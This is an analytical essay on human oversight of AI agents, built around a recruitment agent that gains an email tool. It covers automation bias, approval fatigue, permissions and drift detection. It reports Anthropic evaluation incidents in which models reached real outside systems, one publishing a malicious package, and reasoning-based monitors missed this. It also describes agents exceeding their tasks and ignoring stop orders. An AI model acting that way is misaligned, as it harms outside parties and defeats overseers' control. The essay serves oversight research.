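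An employer may have to tell reviewers about a new capability even without an explicit rule requiring it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that the AI Act requires little of deployers to implement oversight beyond assigning competent, trained overseers with the necessary authority. A regulator could derive a duty to inform from the training requirement, since a recruiter who has never heard of the email tool is hardly trained to oversee the agent. If the employer became the provider by connecting the tool, it must also ensure that the design lets reviewers understand what the agent can now do.

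Both arguments help the recruiter only if someone at the employer realises that an email connection matters under the AI Act. The administrator who made the connection may never have seen the instructions for use, and may not know who approves the shortlists.

### Tests with an unnoticed internet connection

Specialists can also be wrong about what an agent can reach. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can break into computers by having them search for a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. In environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until July, when Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 past runs.

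In September, Anthropic published a fuller account of four incidents, across seven runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The oldest incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions.

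In this case, the agent could reach more than was assumed. The case also shows why a reviewer cannot rely on the agent's own description of its situation. When Anthropic later tried several automated monitors on the records, its newest monitors for blocking actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing the environment as a simulation in its reasoning.

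The missing information does not fully explain what the models did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. By September, it had rerun parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss signs of a real internet connection and pursued their task recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

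However, the lack of information was decisive for the people in charge. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it found the first signs of internet access.

Unlike a deployed high-risk system, the models in these tests were given the task of carrying out an attack, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. The connection was open from the start, so nobody added a capability later, and the tests had no equivalent of the recruiter, whose approval the recruitment agent needed to continue. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that experts disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend to models still in testing, because the AI Act is built around placing products on the market. An employer's recruitment agent is already in use, and once the high-risk rules apply to it, it must keep logs and someone must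 monitor it. The incidents therefore show that experts can hold a wrong assumption about an agent's reach for months, but not how often this happens in ordinary companies.

### Whether a competent reviewer would notice

A critic could reply that a good recruiter does more than read the screen and would soon sense something was wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim. In the study, 36 people with at least basic programming skills were given a series of short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

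In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect and a usable result, participants did more than the compulsory check, but they fixed the defect in only 28. Their additional checks were often too general, such as running the supplied example again. In five cases, a participant's own test exposed the defect, but the participant did not understand the result. After 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

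Skill made a difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six members. Participants also did better in the second half of the study, after they had seen their earlier results. So the objection is partly right, and telling reviewers what they have missed may be worthwhile. But these participants had the code, the requirements and a way to run tests. A recruiter who has no such access to the agent's emails cannot make up for it by being good at judging candidates.

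Participants easily spotted faulty code when the automatic checks failed visibly. A new capability that works smoothly produces no such warning. In the recruitment example, the warning would have to come from applicants. If the recruiter normally writes to unsuccessful applicants, some will reply that they have already heard, and the recruiter will discover the earlier emails after the first vacancy. If the recruiter does not normally write to them, a rejection email will look ordinary to the applicant, and months may pass before anyone complains.

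In Zhong and colleagues' collection, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where this is known. That figure may overstate how often users notice harm immediately, because people rarely report harm they have not noticed. Some harms are also easier to spot than others. For example, a user is more likely to notice a missing file than a message sent to somebody else.

### Stop buttons and strict permissions

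A stop button could also halt the email tool, but only if the recruiter had a reason to press it. Each of the runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The people responsible had plenty of time to stop them but did not, because they did not know about the connection.

Even an alert reviewer may be too late to stop a fast agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A working stop button could have saved only the messages not yet deleted. The employer cannot recall the 200 rejections, and in 40% of the file reports with a known outcome, the user could not recover some or all of what was lost.

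Strict permissions are a better answer because they don't depend on what the reviewer knows. An agent whose account cannot send email cannot reject a candidate by email. A recruitment agent also has a much narrower job than a coding agent, so its permissions can be tighter. For example, the only email it can send might be a fixed acknowledgement.

People who add a capability usually widen the agent's permissions at the same time, as the employer did when it connected the email server. The rejections are then within the agent's permissions. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described similar cases. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. Another said that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited a project's description without being asked. Permission checks would not have stopped these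 actions, because the agents had gone beyond their tasks but not beyond their permissions.

Nannini and colleagues make a related distinction between permission, which blocks forbidden actions, and authority, which ensures that the right person makes an informed decision before an important action. An administrator had permitted the email tool, but the recruiter, who had the authority to decide on applicants, never decided on the rejections. Rules based on an agent's earlier steps can be more precise than a simple permission, but someone still has to anticipate the combination of steps they are meant to catch.

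Fixed permissions also tend to weaken with use. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their reports partly to rigid policies, some too loose to prevent harm and others so strict that users got around them. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 77 reports, the restrictions applied to an agent's built-in file tools but not to commands it ran directly in the operating system, so a blocked agent could use those commands to read or delete the same file. A recruitment agent that cannot run its own commands avoids this loophole.

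Permissions also don't stop the other two changes to the recruitment agent. The search tool leaves out 160 applicants while still only reading the database. The stored shortlists lower the scores of people with career breaks, but the agent still writes only to the score field, as its permissions have always allowed.

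## How much review people can do well

An employer could send every new action to a person for approval. For the email tool, this would supply the missing trigger for review, but it would protect applicants only if the recruiter still read carefully when there were hundreds of requests. It would not help with the search limit or the shortlist memory, because neither produces a new action to approve.

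### Automation bias and approval fatigue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Approval fatigue occurs when people examine requests less carefully as the number of requests grows.

Suppose the agent gives a strong applicant a score of 20. A recruiter shows automation bias if they review only that application all day, see the relevant experience and still trust the score. Approval fatigue is when a recruiter who would have caught the mistake early in the day approves the score after two hundred other requests. Fatigue could also set in if a colleague had written the requests, whereas automation bias depends on trust in the machine. A shorter queue may therefore relieve fatigue without reducing automation bias. The two can also reinforce each other,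 because a long run of correct requests encourages both trust and a habit of approving without checking.

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in flight simulators. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, but they responded correctly to more events overall, 89 compared with 84.

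In a follow-up experiment, neither a second crew member nor a reminder to verify each instruction made a measurable difference. Students who had learned about automation bias beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. For an overseer, an action the agent takes without asking is more like an unannounced event than a wrong instruction.

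In a study closer to the recruitment agent's case, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés with simulated AI models that preferred some racial groups. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people who worked with severely biased models made decisions only slightly less biased than the models' recommendations. A recruiter could therefore pass on much of the bias in the agent's scores even when their workload is light.

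Expertise helps, though studies differ on how much. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This was a harsh test, because the researchers built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe, though it did not make it more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) recorded a rate of 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy and 9.0% among the general public.

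These rates are not comparable, because the studies used different tasks and counted errors differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier experiments, found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did a task from their own work, so a trained recruiter will probably do better than an online volunteer.

Supervision can also improve results. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

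### What happens as requests accumulate

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured approval fatigue among 1,053 paid professional testers using a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

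The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain all of it, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early on. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify replacing most of these requests with its own automated check.

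Ordinary users of the same product approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because most commands are harmless. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can judge as a whole, although they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one.

Review habits also change over months of ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over this period, so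 the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

The agents may have improved, in which case it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is some evidence against that explanation. Even late in the period, these reviewers withheld approval in most of their reviews, so their standards had loosened only gradually.

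### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget that every request draws on. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. A lower threshold sends the person more of the dangerous actions but also more harmless ones, which leaves less attention for the dangerous ones.

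Turan models the tiring reviewer with this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, C is the reviewer's capacity, and r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% of them at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions of a coding agent, deliberately including many difficult cases such as disguised deletion commands. Simple rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The simulation then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that the guard should send to the person:

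| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, sending all actions to the person is less safe than sending about two thirds of them. Attackers can also exploit overload. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of harmless actions to the person, an attacker who surrounds one malicious action with fifty harmless ones has a 40% chance of getting it approved. If the guard sends only 26% of harmless actions, the attacker needs about a hundred of them to have any chance.

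Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed curve, and the paper did not measure fatigue in people. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, whereas most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command early on. Finally, it assumes that one person handles every request without a break, but an employer could divide the requests between two recruiters, each with a fresh budget. The model is a good argument for limiting the load on each reviewer, but it does not show that an employer with enough reviewers should review less.

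Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on what is risky. Three reviewers labelled all 125 actions, and their agreement came to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone produced 40% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.52 would mean the reviewers agreed about 71% of the time.

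However, the three reviewers were language models playing cautious, pragmatic and strictly compliant roles, and those roles produced some of the disagreement. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. In a separate part of Yan's study of permission rules, three people labelled 120 tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and by whether they affect others, and agreed closely (kappa 0.89). Those questions are more factual than whether an action is "too risky to run alone", which also depends on how much risk a person accepts. An employer could therefore get more consistent reviews by asking narrower questions, such as whether an email tells an applicant the outcome.

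### Rules that users write in advance

People who cannot answer every request well might do better to decide in advance. Yan tested this in the experiment described earlier, where seven of the simulated assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Yan preregistered the study, which means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. It compared three arrangements:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
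- 44 people decided on the ten actions that an AI model had passed to them, including all seven beyond the task. The other eight ran automatically.
- 35 people wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Those who worked with the AI model blocked 53.9%, and the rule-writers blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI-assisted group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

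Yan recruited extra rule-writers late in the study to balance the groups, so assignment was not fully random. In the initial randomised sample of 94, the rule-writers blocked 25 points less than the people who approved actions one by one. This comparison avoids possible bias from the later recruitment, but it is less precise because only 16 of the 94 people wrote rules. The interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

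The rules failed mainly because most of them had the agent ask for approval instead of settling the decision in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing the task required, but 23 of the 35 participants who wrote rules chose "ask".

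The rule-writers answered 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% for people who saw every request. This suggests that the number of requests is not the only thing that affects how carefully people review them. The comparison is not strict, because the rule-writers saw only the actions their own rules had marked "ask". Yan cannot tell why they approved more, but perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger. Including the time to write the rules, they spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

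The option to write rules is therefore a weak safeguard for ordinary users if most of the rules only postpone the decision. The experiment cannot show how trained overseers would do. Participants received $10 for about eleven minutes, their decisions had no real consequences, and the four categories were broad. An HR department could write a much narrower rule, such as "never send an applicant anything except the standard acknowledgement". The experiment also compared whole arrangements, so it does not isolate the effect of letting users write the rules.

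### How developers approve actions

Experience with agents does not guarantee careful approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. That figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

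Knowing about the risks was associated with less careful review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers accounted for frequency and length of use.

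These are self-reports, and a quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. The researchers also kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and suspicious ones.

Wu and colleagues end with four hypotheses that they did not test. They suggest that people review requests more closely when they can preview an action's effects, and less closely when they already watch the agent and interrupt it. They also suggest that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session, and that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they do not fully understand. The survey is not evidence for approval fatigue, which is the third of these untested hypotheses.

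Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An employer should therefore be wary of software that starts sending rejections without asking because someone approved the last two hundred.

### A recruiter's working day

Some workloads are impossible even for a reviewer who never tires. Suppose a recruiter at a large employer approves 40 shortlists a day and spends six minutes on each, which takes four hours. The agent then starts proposing 300 emails a day as well. At one minute each, the emails add five hours, for a total of nine, not counting any time spent talking to candidates. To fit the reviews alone into an eight-hour day, the recruiter would have to cut the time per email to 48 seconds or the time per shortlist to four and a half minutes.

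Suppose that six of the 300 emails are mistaken rejections, and that the recruiter notices every mistake in the emails they read. The employer could have the recruiter read a random fifth of the emails. Alternatively, the program could hold for the recruiter only the emails that appear to reject, invite or question an applicant, say 60 of the 300, and send the rest as routine acknowledgements. Suppose also that the program wrongly treats one of the six mistaken rejections as routine.

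| Arrangement | Emails read | Total working time | Mistaken rejections sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every email | 300 | 9 hours | 0 |
| Read a random fifth | 60 | 5 hours | 4.8 on average |
| Read the emails the program holds | 60 | 5 hours | 1 |

Sampling saves four hours but stops few individual mistakes. It is much better at revealing that something is wrong. The sample has about a 74% chance of containing at least one of the six mistakes on any one day, and over a 99% chance across five such days. Discovering a problem this way helps later applicants more than those already rejected.

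Selective escalation also saves four hours, and it stops more mistakes if the program sorts the emails well, which is itself difficult. The recruiter could also read a random tenth of the other 240 emails, which would take 24 minutes. If the sorting missed one mistaken rejection every day, this check would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one within twenty working days.

The table overstates how many mistakes reading everything would stop, because a recruiter who reads 300 emails will miss some. Let p be the share of mistakes the recruiter catches when reading 60 emails, and q the share when reading 300. Reading everything stops 6q mistakes and selective escalation stops 5p, so selective escalation is safer whenever q is less than five sixths of p. In Anthropic's experiment, the rate after fifty requests was less than a third of the early rate, so a recruiter's accuracy could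 plausibly fall that far. The employer could measure p and q for its own staff by planting known mistakes in a test environment, as AESIA suggests.

Hiring a second recruiter would also solve the time problem. Skitka's results suggest the two should divide the emails, since a second person watching the same events did not help.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It also recommends that people rotate between tasks and that nobody give an approval they would benefit from. That would rule out a recruiter with a target for filling vacancies quickly.

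### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Even with a manageable workload, reviewers might slowly lose the ability to judge the work. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, which the AI takes over. For example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. On this view, a better AI system can weaken oversight. Wu and colleagues trace a similar idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted in 1983 that people get less practice at catching failures as failures become rarer.

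The article's figures show AI systems overtaking experts on difficult tests. This can happen without the experts becoming worse, and the article does not measure any loss of skill.

Medical research offers some indirect support. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports experimental evidence that AI support can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses, while its convenience may lead them to think of fewer possibilities themselves. In the radiologist experiment, the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions, which suggests why a loss of experience would matter. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not test whether anyone's skill had declined.

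However, most of the physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* did not fear losing their clinical autonomy. This is weak evidence, because the interviews were a pretest and people may not notice their own skills fading. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives a better reason for doubt, because its participants improved once they had seen their earlier results. Supervising an agent can therefore build skill if people learn what they missed.

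An employer can act before this question is settled. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Once a month, the recruiter could draft a shortlist from the applications alone and then compare it with the agent's, which would provide both practice and feedback. At two minutes per application, the employer would have to set aside seven hours for a vacancy with 210 applicants.

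## Detecting that an agent no longer matches its assessment

Even a skilled recruiter with plenty of time will miss an email tool that never appears on the screen. Software can help by comparing the agent in use with a record of the agent the provider assessed. It can compare some parts exactly, such as the list of tools, and a single difference proves that something changed. Other parts, such as the scores the agent gives, vary from run to run, so the software has to compare them statistically.

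### Inventories and snapshots

A capability inventory lists an agent's tools, permissions, model version, memory and policies (the rules on when the program must pause or refuse). A snapshot is a copy of that inventory on a particular date. The provider keeps the snapshot from the assessment and compares later ones with it. For the recruitment agent, the comparison after a year would look like this:

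| Part | At assessment | A year later | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One exact version | The same version | No change |
| Tools | Search, scoring, shortlist | The same, plus email | A new tool |
| Tool definitions | The search returns applications for a vacancy | The same text | Nothing, although the search now stops at fifty |
| Permissions | Read applications, write scores and drafts | The same, plus email to any address | A new permission |
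| Memory | Empty | Sixty shortlists | The memory has grown, with unknown effect |
| Policies | A recruiter approves the shortlist | The same | No review point covers the new tool |

The comparison easily finds the email tool but misses the search limit. It would also miss a new combination of old tools, because every entry would stay the same.

The inventory should take an agent's permissions from the database or mail server that enforces them, because the agent's own configuration file can be out of date. If an administrator gives write access to a group of accounts that includes the agent's, the file may still describe that account as read-only. The inventory should also record the exact model version, because suppliers often offer a general name that always points to their newest version.

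The provider should also compare each snapshot with the one from the assessment, not only with last week's, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, suggests keeping an agent's limits in a separately versioned file, called an "operating envelope", when those limits change faster than the rest of the specification. An employer that added people to the list the agent may email would then create a new version of the limits, even if the description of the agent's task stayed the same.

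### Fingerprints and renewed consent

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed in June 2025 to add fingerprints and digital signatures to the Model Context Protocol. Under their proposal, a tool definition includes the tool's name, description, inputs, outputs, version number and required permissions. The check works as follows:

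1. The supplier signs the definition with a secret key.
2. When the agent's application first receives the definition, it verifies the signature with the supplier's public key. If this fails, it rejects the tool.
3. The application asks a person to approve the tool. After approval, it stores the version number, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition.
4. When it connects again later, the application verifies the signature and calculates the fingerprint of the definition it has just received.
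5. If the version number and fingerprint match the stored ones, the agent can use the tool. If the text has changed under the same version number, the application records possible tampering and asks for approval again. A new version number also requires fresh approval.
6. If the person agrees, the application stores the new fingerprint. If not, it rejects the tool.

The signature shows who wrote the definition, and the fingerprint shows whether it is still the one the person approved. Both are necessary, because a genuine supplier can sign a harmful change. Suppose the employer approved an email tool that could send only a standard acknowledgement. If the supplier then added a free-text field, the signature would still be valid but the fingerprint would differ, and the application would withhold the tool until someone approved the new definition.

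Fresh consent helps the recruiter only if the request reaches somebody who knows which actions need review, and it might instead reach an administrator who checks only that the email connection works. Correcting a spelling mistake triggers the same request as adding a payment function. Requests may also be frequent, since Liu and colleagues found that suppliers had modified about a third of their original tools by the latest version.

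Kraishan recommends that the MCP registry publish a machine-readable comparison between versions, so that applications can show people what changed. An application could then treat new inputs and permissions as more urgent than new wording, but it should not ignore wording, because the model reads the description when it chooses a tool.

Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible. They report no tests of how many harmful changes it stops or how carefully people answer the requests.

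The registry does not record versions of tool definitions, so Kraishan also advises applications to protect themselves by "pinning". On first use, the application records the server's address and a fingerprint of any software package it installs. It shows the user any later deviation, and a move to a different host requires new consent. Pinning assumes that the first version was acceptable. For a high-risk agent, the provider should therefore pin the tools it assessed, instead of letting each employer's application pin the version it finds at installation.

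### What a fingerprint misses

When the supplier limited the search to fifty applications, the definition stayed the same, so the signature would still be valid and the fingerprint would still match.

Bhatt and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a wallpaper tool that begins uploading the user's financial documents without changing its name or version number. They propose that the signed definition also include a fingerprint of the server's API contract, a document that describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. This would reveal a new input field. But it would miss the search limit unless the contract stated how many results to return, and it would miss the uploads if the wallpaper tool still accepted the same requests. The supplier also provides this fingerprint, so a dishonest supplier could leave it unchanged.

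Pinning a software package gives better protection, because the fingerprint covers the program itself. If the employer runs the search server on its own computers from a pinned package, the supplier can't change the code unnoticed. This is often possible in principle, since 73.1% of the version records in Kraishan's census list an installable package (35.9% list a remote address). But a pinned program may still rely on an outside service that changes.

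The provider can test what a remote tool does. For example, the provider could keep an invented vacancy with 210 applications in the database and run the search every night. On the first night after the supplier's change, the search would return only fifty applications. This test needs no statistics because the provider already knows the right answer.

*Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, applies a similar idea to whole agents. Its AgentTrust framework uses artificial test tasks and records of real runs to check whether an agent does what it declares. Such tests find only the kinds of change that someone thought to test for. In Kraishan's security scan, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding, though careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the findings. A provider with many tools might therefore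 test those with unstable registry entries most often.

### Drift and ordinary variation

No test with a single right answer can measure the effect of the shortlist memory. An agent might give the same application 71 points today and 68 tomorrow, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. Average scores also change when different people apply. If applicants with career breaks score three points lower this month, the cause might be chance, a weaker group of applicants or the memory.

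A baseline records how the agent behaved in its assessed state, including how much its behaviour varied. The provider can create one by running the agent repeatedly on the same test applications, so that differences between applicants don't affect the comparison. If an application's score typically varies by three points between runs, a three-point fall on one application could easily be due to chance. But the average over 500 applications would typically vary by only about 0.13 points if the variations were independent, so a three-point fall in that average would be very hard to attribute to chance.

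*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose runs vary, passes an agent only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the required level. An agent that succeeds in 95 of 100 runs would fail a 90% requirement, because its 95% confidence interval starts at about 89%. It would pass with 950 successes in 1,000 runs.

The provider also has to decide which differences matter. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* defines a set of acceptable outcomes rather than one correct sequence of tool calls. An agent that started reading scanned CVs directly instead of using its text-recognition tool would not set off an alarm as long as it read them correctly.

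### Six cases in 1,000 runs

Suppose that the provider tested the recruitment agent in 2,000 runs, and it never scored an applicant without opening the application. The agent could have done so, but it didn't. If the true rate of this action was p, the chance of never seeing it in 2,000 independent runs was:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0015, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.15%. A more frequent action would have had less than a 5% chance of going unobserved.

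The employer then checks 1,000 live runs and finds six cases. Even at the upper bound, it should expect only 1.5 cases, and the chance of six or more is less than 0.5%. This is strong evidence that the agent or its circumstances have changed. The cause is still unknown and might be the memory, a new model or a batch of files that the agent cannot open.

The employer needs no such calculation for an action that should be impossible. The recruitment agent had no email tool when it was assessed, so a single email from it proves that its capabilities have changed.

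The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If all six cases came from one vacancy with damaged files, they would be much weaker evidence. The calculation also assumes that the employer chose to check this action before looking at the logs. Someone who searches the logs for anything unusual among hundreds of possible actions will find some coincidences.

Finally, the figure is for one planned check. If the employer repeated the check on a new batch every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach slightly over 5%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a test that stays valid however often someone checks the results. The paper uses it to certify that agents are reliable enough, but the same mathematics can show whether an unwanted action has become more common.

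For example, the employer could test a rate of 0.15% against a suspected rate of 0.6%. The evidence score starts at 1. Each run with the unwanted action multiplies it by 4, and each run without it multiplies it by about 0.9955. Setting the alarm at a score of 20 keeps the lifetime chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Six cases in 1,000 runs would bring the score to about 46, which would trigger the alarm. Limiting the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 0.5% would require a score of 200, so six cases would not be enough. The employer can check the results at any time, but needs more evidence to do so.

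### False alarms and delay

A low threshold catches changes early but produces more false alarms. Suppose an agent normally takes an unwanted action in 0.1% of its runs, and a change raises this to 0.5%. The agent does 1,000 runs a month, and the employer restarts the count of unwanted actions each month.

| Cases needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm each month | Chance of catching the change in the first month | Average wait after the change |
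|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 88% | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 1.9% | 74% | 1.4 months |
| 6 | 0.06% | 38% | 2.6 months |

With a threshold of three, the employer can expect a false alarm about once a year. That seems acceptable for one action, but an employer monitoring fifty might get four false alarms a month, and its staff might start to ignore them. A threshold of six avoids this problem but takes much longer to detect the change.

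The right threshold depends on the harm. Two and a half months is a long time if the agent is rejecting people unfairly, but may be acceptable if it is only formatting its summaries badly. For irreversible actions, even a sensitive statistical alarm is a poor safeguard, because it needs several cases before it goes off.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines many signs of change into one number. The Agent Stability Index (ASI) has twelve measures in four groups:

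- Response consistency has a weight of 0.30. It covers the meaning of the outputs, the steps of reasoning and how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.
- Tool usage has a weight of 0.25. It covers which tools the agent selects, in what order and with what inputs.
- Coordination between agents also has a weight of 0.25. It covers agreement, the handover of tasks and whether each agent keeps to its role.
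- Behavioural boundaries have a weight of 0.20. They cover the length of outputs, new types of error and how often people have to intervene.

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The index is a weighted sum of the average for each group of measures. The baseline is the agent's first 20 interactions. Each later value of the index covers a window of 50 interactions, and three values in a row below 0.75 trigger an alarm.

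The weights make the index a poor detector of a new tool. If all three tool measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfectly stable, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is still not low enough for an alarm. The three-window rule adds delay. Unless the windows overlap, they cover 150 interactions, and the recruitment agent might have sent many rejections by then.

Twenty interactions are also a small baseline. By the calculation used above, an action that never occurs in 20 runs could still have a true rate of almost 14%. Because those interactions come from the start of use, the index measures change since then, not how far the agent has moved from what was assessed. The intervention measure could also make the agent look more stable if recruiters become tired and stop correcting it.

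Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Adding examples of early behaviour to the prompt reduced drift by 70.4%.

These figures come from the simulation, although the paper's limitations section discusses them as if they came from real financial companies. They cannot show how often deployed agents drift or how many false alarms the index would produce. The separate measures are more useful than the total, because an employer that tracked tool selection by itself would notice an agent using an email tool, which the combined index could hide.

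### Agent Behavioral Contracts

A second approach compares the agent's behaviour with written rules as well as with its past behaviour. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract as C = (P, I, G, R), where P is the set of conditions that must hold before the agent starts, I the conditions that must hold throughout, G the limits on its actions, and R the steps for recovering from a violation. The agent may never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers in time.

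An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if two statements are true over a session:

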